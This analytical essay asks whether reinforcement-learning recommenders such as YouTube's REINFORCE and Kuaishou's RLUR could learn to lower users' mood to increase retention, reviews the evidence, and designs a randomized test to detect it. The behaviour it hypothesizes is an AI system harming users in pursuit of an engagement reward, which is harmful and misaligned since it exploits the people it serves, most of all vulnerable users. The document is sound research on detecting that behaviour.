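The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same length, but one is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the visits are no longer worth it to the user, who then abruptly quits.

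In the model, people stop using an app once it does them more harm than good, which gives the satisfaction defence some support. But this gives users little protection. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed with the longest sessions has exactly zero net value to the user, yet users still return to it. A return visit in this model shows only that the app is no worse than the alternative, and even that assumes people never open an app on impulse. Agarwal and colleagues built on the model and dropped that assumption.

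The model doesn't include mood, but low mood could reduce *W*, because going out or calling a friend may seem hardly worth the effort to a dejected person. Suppose *W* falls from 1 to 0.8 while the videos stay as enjoyable as before. The last feed in the table then has a net value of about 2.5, so the user keeps coming back, for sessions of nearly 16 items. The considered self has made a reasonable choice each time, even if the feed caused the low mood. If low mood reduced enjoyment of the videos much more than of the alternatives, as the withdrawal account suggests it might, the user would quit sooner.

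### Tests that also measured satisfaction or well-being

A long A/B test that tracked both return visits and how people felt would be the most direct way to settle the question. Platforms have run a few tests that come close. In 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions" and kept the old ranking for a comparison group. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the new ranking raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people after six months found no difference in general well-being. If half were in each group, the survey could have detected a difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations.

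Other tests had similar results. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but didn't change general well-being. In 2020, a largely chronological feed reduced time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes of this kind usually shift broad measures, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

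In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative feed algorithms without the platforms' help. They used a browser extension to reorder, replace or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. Five groups each got a different algorithm, designed to favour constructive posts, posts that appeal to both political sides, or reliable news, and a control group kept the normal feed.

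Across all five algorithms, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase on X coincided with slightly more negative reported experiences on social media and no change in well-being, but the experience measure wasn't specific to X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and active time isn't the same as retention.

These null results are reassuring about large average effects on well-being, but less so about small ones, because platforms can measure use far more precisely than feelings. YouTube's tests can detect a 0.05% change in use. If a recommender gained that much by making people very slightly sadder, a typical test could miss the effect on mood. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. They give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most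 people but may harm someone with an eating disorder.

### A job platform that targeted retention

Few published tests change a recommender's target and little else. One exception comes from the job-matching service Wantedly Visit. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) compares a ranking that maximizes matches with one designed to keep job seekers from leaving.

The match ranking orders candidates for each recruiter by the probability that the recruiter will contact them multiplied by the probability that they will reply. This produces many matches, but the same popular candidates get most of the attention. In the company's logs, people with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches made little difference for people who already had several. The retention ranking therefore raises the scores of candidates whom fewer than three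 recruiters have recently contacted, if they have a reasonable chance of a match. The boost shrinks as a candidate appears near the top of more lists.

For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters used each ranking. The odds that a job seeker left were 4.3% lower with the retention ranking, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.128) and is compatible with anything from a drop of about 10% to a rise of 1%. Total matches were 5.4% higher, but that difference wasn't significant either.

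If the effect is real, it supports the satisfaction defence, since the platform would be keeping people by giving neglected users more of what they came for. But engineers chose that mechanism, whereas RLUR learns its own. The researchers didn't ask job seekers whether they were satisfied. Retention is also an odd measure of success for a job service, because a person who finds a good job and stops logging in counts as a loss.

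### What company documents say about ranking goals

In December 2021, *The New York Times* described an internal TikTok document called "TikTok Algo 101". Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists the document's four goals for the algorithm as "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". According to Gizmodo, the newspaper reported that the company's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and that the algorithm optimized for the related measures of retention and time spent. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* says a TikTok spokeswoman confirmed the document was authentic and said engineers had written it for nontechnical employees.

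*What makes TikTok tick* reports that the employee who shared the internal TikTok document was disturbed that the company was distributing content that could encourage self-harm. That allegation concerns what the feed showed people, and the published accounts of the document don't describe a goal of lowering anyone's mood. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* reports that engineers expected people to get bored and leave if they saw only one type of video, and proposed changes to prevent this. A feed designed to retain users might therefore interrupt a long run of sad videos simply because it was monotonous.

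The document gives a simplified formula that scores each video by combining likes, comments, plays and time spent, much like the formulas that Kuaishou and Twitter have published. It doesn't show that TikTok used RL. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the newspaper, called the recommendation engine "traditional stuff", quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to large amounts of data and highly engaged users.

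Cunningham and colleagues explain how a company can pursue retention without training on it. They distinguish four levels of objective: company-wide goals, team goals measured over 6 to 12 months, the results that decide whether a change launches, and the predictions inside the ranking formula. A company can aim for more daily users while its formula predicts only clicks and likes. Platforms often want the formula's weights to maximize retention, but they have no agreed way to find such weights. Experiments can test only a few sets of weights, and logs mix the effect of the weights with unobserved differences between users and sessions, such as mood.

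An internal Facebook document cited by Cunningham and colleagues shows why companies rarely use reported satisfaction the way they use retention. It describes measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Facebook also knew that engagement could mislead it about what users liked. Mark Zuckerberg wrote publicly in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

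Thousands of lawsuits allege that social media companies deliberately made their platforms addictive. In March 2026, the decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for doing so (Allcott et al., 2026 brief). The decision doesn't settle whether the companies used RL or exploited low mood, because a company can design an addictive platform without doing either.

Some evidence on how much behaviour reveals about people's wishes comes from an earlier case, which Massachusetts brought against Meta in 2023. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in the case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default.

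## Could a deployed system learn to lower mood, and how would one find out?

Even if content changes mood and low mood raises use, a recommender can act on this only if it learns the connection in training. That depends on how far ahead it counts rewards, how much its inputs reveal about mood, how much it controls the emotional tone of a feed, and whether the effect is large enough to detect.

### Two systems with opposite limitations

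YouTube's REINFORCE system and Kuaishou's RLUR differ on most of these points.

| | YouTube's REINFORCE system | Kuaishou's RLUR |
|---|---|---|
| Period over which rewards count | 4–10 hours | About 20 sessions |
| Possible traces of mood | Time, device, videos watched | Responses to the last 18 videos |
| What the system chooses | Individual videos, out of millions | Eight ranking weights |

The YouTube system has fine control over content, so it could learn to recommend break-up songs to one person and war reports to another, without any label for sadness, if those videos tended to precede long evenings of viewing. But its planning horizon is only about one evening. Chen and colleagues also leave videos that the user doesn't click on out of the user's state, because people are unlikely to notice them. The system therefore can't distinguish someone who scrolls listlessly past ten comedies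 from someone who never saw them.

RLUR optimizes over a long enough period to account for a mood that lasts several days, and its inputs include a run of skipped videos, but its control over content is crude. Suppose a break-up clip has a predicted long-view probability of 0.6 and a like probability of 0.1, while a comedy clip has 0.4 for each. With equal weights, the comedy clip ranks higher, 0.8 to 0.7. Tripling the weight on long views ranks the break-up clip higher, 1.9 to 1.6, but it also promotes documentaries, recipes and anything else that people watch to the end without liking. RLUR could make a feed sadder only to the extent that sad videos share a distinctive pattern of predictions.

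However, the effects of eight weights are much easier to learn than the effects of millions of videos. RLUR varies the weights slightly at random with every request, so its logs contain several small experiments on each user per session.

### Why slow effects are hard to learn

According to Maystre and colleagues, people's viewing varies so much that even large, lasting changes to recommendations often can't be told apart from noise in big A/B tests. A single recommendation has a far smaller effect.

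In the two-mood model, with γ at 0.95 and nobody leaving, one dispiriting session for a neutral user added a net 2.9 minutes to the expected total. If that total varied between users with a standard deviation of 150 minutes (an invented figure), a randomized comparison would need about 42,000 users per option to detect the gain reliably, which is easy for a large platform. If the real gain were a hundred times smaller, the comparison would need 420 million users per option. That is more than the 400 million people who use Kuaishou on a given day, although a platform can learn from the same person many times.

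Noise isn't the only obstacle. Mladenov and colleagues also work out how badly a hidden state can mislead a long-horizon system. They define the advantage of an action as the gap in long-term value between the best action and the next best. The system works from an imperfect summary of the user, which can distort its estimates of long-term value by up to

ε × r / (1 − γ)²

Here ε measures how badly the summary predicts the user's next state, and r is the largest reward in one step. If the advantage is less than twice the worst-case error in estimated value, the system may choose the wrong action. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that error 100 times as large. So a longer horizon gives the system more reason to account for mood, but it can also make the value of changing mood harder to estimate.

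Repeating actions, a remedy called advantage amplification, can help a good deal. If the user changes slowly, five repetitions at γ = 0.95 make the gap in value between actions about 4.5 times as large. In the noisy Choc and Kale simulation, repetition nearly doubled performance in the best case, at γ = 0.99. Giving the system a small artificial penalty for each switch also helped, though less, and too large a penalty made performance worse.

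Real platforms may unintentionally amplify slow effects, because a feed that follows one sad song with ten more effectively repeats the same action, and an A/B test keeps a whole policy fixed for weeks.

A recommender may also learn its effects on mood more easily than its effects on satisfaction. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that recommendations can influence hidden states, such as satisfaction, over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. At Kuaishou's average of 125 interactions a day, that is 80 to 800 days. A low mood lasting three days spans about 375 interactions. The shorter delay makes it easier to connect a video with its consequences, but leaves less time for the mood to produce extra use.

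### A simulation in which SlateQ behaves short-sightedly

A system with a long-horizon algorithm can also act as if only the present counted. In *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pantea (2022) trained SlateQ on simulated users with a limited time budget. High-quality items restored some of that time, so a system that planned ahead could lengthen sessions by favouring quality over an exact match with the user's interests.

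SlateQ raised engagement by 9% to 14% over random recommendations, but the average quality of the items it recommended barely changed. It matched people's current interests instead of guiding them towards better items. Pantea attributes this to the discount factor of 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of only two steps.

The result is weak evidence about horizons in general, because the thesis tested only one discount factor and three random seeds. The simulated reward for patience was also small. With the thesis's settings, a typical item gives back about 6% of the time spent on it and a perfect one about 11%, so a feed of perfect items would lengthen sessions by only about 6%. A system with γ at 0.95 might have ignored quality too. The thesis does show that using RL doesn't guarantee that a recommender will plan ahead.

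### What large numbers of users can fix

Platforms, however, have enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues detected a 0.07% rise in watch time in a test group of 5% of YouTube's users. Training draws on the same logs as such tests, so it might pick up effects too small for a study of a few hundred people to find. It could do so without representing mood, as the two-mood model showed.

A system can learn despite long delays by using surrogates like those in Google's study. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reviews three ways of using them. If late-night scrolling predicted more visits the next week, a system could be rewarded for the scrolling that same night. Compared with a model trained to predict the next song, Matveev and colleagues' RL recommender was less likely to retrieve songs associated with poor reward later in the same session. This was an offline test, but it suggests that a system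 can learn about delayed consequences from logs.

Adding users reduces random noise but doesn't reveal a mood the system can't observe. Mladenov and colleagues distinguish error caused by too little data from error caused by an imperfect summary of the user, which remains however much data the system collects. Suppose dejected people both receive more sad videos and watch for longer. A system that can't detect the dejection may treat the videos as the cause of the extra viewing. It could then serve more of them and lower people's mood by mistake, even if the videos had no effect on how long people watch. The random variation in RLUR's weights offers some protection against this.

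Judging from the published designs, these systems could most easily learn an effect that appears within days and works in the same direction for most people. RLUR could plausibly learn to show users in general slightly more dispiriting content if doing so brought them back sooner. YouTube's early system could learn that certain videos keep people watching longer in an evening. Planning to depress a particular person over several days would require RLUR's time horizon, the YouTube system's control over individual videos, and a way to infer that person's mood.

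### A test that could settle the question

A platform could find out by randomly assigning users to one of two recommenders with the same network, inputs, candidate videos and reward. The recommenders would differ only in horizon, with one trained at γ = 0 and the other at γ = 0.95.

YouTube's live test of SlateQ came close to this test, but Ie and colleagues ran it for only three weeks and reported only engagement. The new test would also measure mood. It would run for four to six months because RLUR's gains took 100 days to level off and, as Maystre and colleagues warn, early results can badly understate long-run effects.

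A clean test would reward both recommenders for watch time after each request. Setting γ to 0 would then rule out credit for later requests as well as later sessions, unlike in the simulation by Cai and colleagues. To test RLUR's own objective, a platform could add a third group whose recommender is rewarded for quick returns.

Throughout the test, the platform would record how long each user's sessions last, how soon they return and whether they leave the platform. It would also ask a sample of users at random times how they feel. If the long-horizon system had learned to exploit low mood, its users would feel worse on average. The system would also show dispiriting content to people in a neutral mood, who would watch less of it at first but later make up the lost time through longer sessions or quicker returns.

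Neither lower mood among users nor sadder feeds would be enough alone to show that a system had learned to lower mood. Heavier use might lower mood by reducing sleep, whatever people watched, and the system might be showing sadder content in response to users who were already low.

| Mood with γ = 0.95, compared with γ = 0 | What neutral users see | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | More dispiriting content, at a short-term cost in watch time | The system gains from lowering mood |
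| Lower | Much the same content | Side effect of heavier use |
| No detectable difference | More dispiriting content | The content hardly affects mood |
| Higher | Less dispiriting content | A long horizon protects users |

Even in the first case, sadness might not be what brings users back. A running news story can make people sad, but they may return because they are curious about what happened next. Researchers could check whether the pattern also holds for sad songs and other content that has no next instalment.

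Part of the test requires no new exposure. Researchers could give both trained systems the records of people who had just reported a neutral mood and compare the videos each would choose. If the γ = 0.95 system consistently picked sadder videos with a lower predicted watch time, it would be giving up immediate reward for something later. This is the choice that the reply to zdgroff's post proposed, applied to mood. The comparison would show the system's choices, but not how people would respond to them.

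### How many people it would take

For two equal groups, the number of survey respondents needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *d* is the difference in mood, in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 0.01, *n* is about 157,000. If 5% of people answer, the platform has to invite about 3.1 million users in each group, or 6.3 million altogether.

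| Difference in mood (standard deviations) | Respondents per group | Invitations per group at a 5% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 3,500 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | 87,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 785,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 3.1 million |

Most studies are designed to detect much larger effects. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial that paid some people to stop using AI for a time, recruited 625 participants to detect a difference of at least 0.3 standard deviations.

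Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) provide a better benchmark in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The two experiments had about 35,000 participants, so the proposed test would need roughly nine times as many respondents.

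A difference of 0.01 is a sixth of the Facebook effect, and changing a recommender's horizon is a much smaller intervention than removing the platform. A difference that small would still matter on a large platform. Business Today (2026) reports that the Facebook effect is equivalent to about 3.8% more people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A sixth of that would be about 6 people in 1,000, or some 2.5 million of Kuaishou's daily users.

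Asking each respondent several times would reduce the number of respondents needed. If four answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the number would fall from 157,000 to about 98,000 per group. If only 2% of users responded, as in Google's satisfaction surveys, a platform would have to invite nearly 8 million users per group to get 157,000 respondents.

The platform can count departures without a survey, so it can include everyone it invited. If 2% of users leave during the test, then with 3.1 million people in each group, the platform could detect a difference of about 0.03 percentage points between groups. That would help fill the gap in the evidence about quitting.

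### Who answers the survey

With an effect this small, a slight bias in who answers the survey could produce a false result. For example, 20% of users in both groups might be in low mood, with 4% of them answering, compared with 5.25% of everyone else. If the long-horizon system raised the response rate among its low-mood users to 4.1%, its group would look worse by 0.009 standard deviations even if mood did not differ between the groups.

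The long-horizon system could easily change who answers a mood survey, because it is meant to bring people back more often and so gives them more chances to see a survey inside the app. The platform should therefore send invitations by text message or email at random times, whether or not the person has opened the app. It could also offer a random subset of non-respondents a much larger payment, to see whether their answers differ from those of the people who had already responded.

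Survey invitations sent outside the app also reach people who have stopped using it. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) linked survey answers to Facebook's logs but recruited only people who were using Facebook. The paper notes that deactivations among people with problematic use may therefore have been more common than it found. A mood survey limited to current users would likewise miss anyone who left because the feed lowered their mood.

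Allcott and colleagues asked about feelings over the previous four weeks. The same questions would be useful at the end of the test, along with one about how users feel at that moment, because a low mood that lasts two days might not show up in a month's average.

### Users who affect one another

The two recommenders would also influence each other through their training data. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this "symbiosis bias". They analysed a test in which a large platform promoted recent content in some countries but not in others. Among the untreated countries, those whose viewing overlapped more with the treated countries also engaged more with the promoted content, which suggests that the effect spread through the data.

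If both versions in the mood test trained on shared logs, the short-sighted one would learn partly from people whose moods the other had altered. This would probably make the two feeds more alike and hide some of the difference. The simplest remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users. Brennan and colleagues caution that each model then has less data, which can bias the comparison if this worsens one model's performance more than the other's. With 3.1 million users in each group, though, Kuaishou would still collect almost 400 million interactions a day for each model. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete separation is often infeasible, partly because platforms have many components that learn from the same logs.

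Separate data doesn't stop people from affecting one another directly. A woman with the long-horizon feed may send a bleak video to a friend with the other feed, or be less pleasant to be around. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that trials which assign individuals measure the effect of changing one person's use while everyone else's stays the same. Such trials can miss harms that appear only when a whole community changes. Felton recommends assigning entire groups, such as schools or towns, to the same condition.

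Assigning whole towns rather than individuals requires more respondents, because people in the same town have similar moods for many reasons unrelated to the recommender. With 1,000 respondents per town, even a correlation of 0.001 between their moods would double the number needed. A platform might start by assigning individuals and move to towns only if the first test were inconclusive.

Felton also distinguishes joining a platform from quitting it. Most people in this test would have used some version of the feed for years, and any habits they had formed might persist after a switch to γ = 0. The platform should therefore analyse new accounts separately.

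### Consent, harm and stopping rules

The ethics of the test depend on which recommender the platform already uses. If it uses a short-sighted one, the test would expose millions of people to a system that might depress them. If everyone already has the long-horizon version, the test exposes nobody to a new risk, and half the participants get a possibly safer feed. The test would be easier to justify on Kuaishou, which has launched RLUR across its app, than on a platform that only predicts clicks.

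Participants should still agree to take part. Allcott and colleagues obtained consent and asked both groups to leave the platform for at least a week, so everyone knew they were in a study of deactivation. Researchers running a mood test could likewise tell all participants that it compares two ways of training a feed, without saying which one their feed uses. Requiring consent would reduce the number of participants, and the people who agreed might differ from those who refused. The platform should exclude children and anyone who has sought help through its self-harm tools, and let participants return to the ordinary feed at any time.

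A test that needs 157,000 respondents per group could stop long before the end if the long-horizon feed lowered mood by 0.05 standard deviations, since about 6,300 per group are enough to detect a difference of that size. But checking the data five times, each at the 5% level, gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, so the researchers would have to set stricter thresholds in advance. They would also have to let a board outside the company decide whether to stop. The board should look at vulnerable groups separately, since a harmless average could hide a serious effect on lonely users.

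### What outsiders could do

Only a platform can change its recommender's discount factor. Outsiders can reorder a feed with a browser extension, as Stray and colleagues did, but they can't retrain the recommender. Even with 10,000 volunteers in two equal groups, outsiders couldn't detect a difference in mood smaller than about 0.06 standard deviations.

Logs of what people watched, even when linked to mood surveys, could mislead researchers about a feed's effect on mood unless the platform had also assigned feeds at random. Without random assignment, the logs would show only correlations. Allcott and colleagues compared their experimental results with the correlations that researchers usually rely on and found that the correlations were biased in unpredictable directions.

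Two other kinds of access would be more useful. Auditors with copies of the trained systems could run the comparison on records of neutral users, without changing anyone's feed. Outside researchers could also add mood surveys to long A/B tests that a platform already runs, provided the versions differ in their horizon.

The 2020 election study shows that a company can accept such an arrangement. Meta drew the samples, placed the invitations at the top of people's feeds and deactivated the accounts. The independent academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text. Meta could not block publication.
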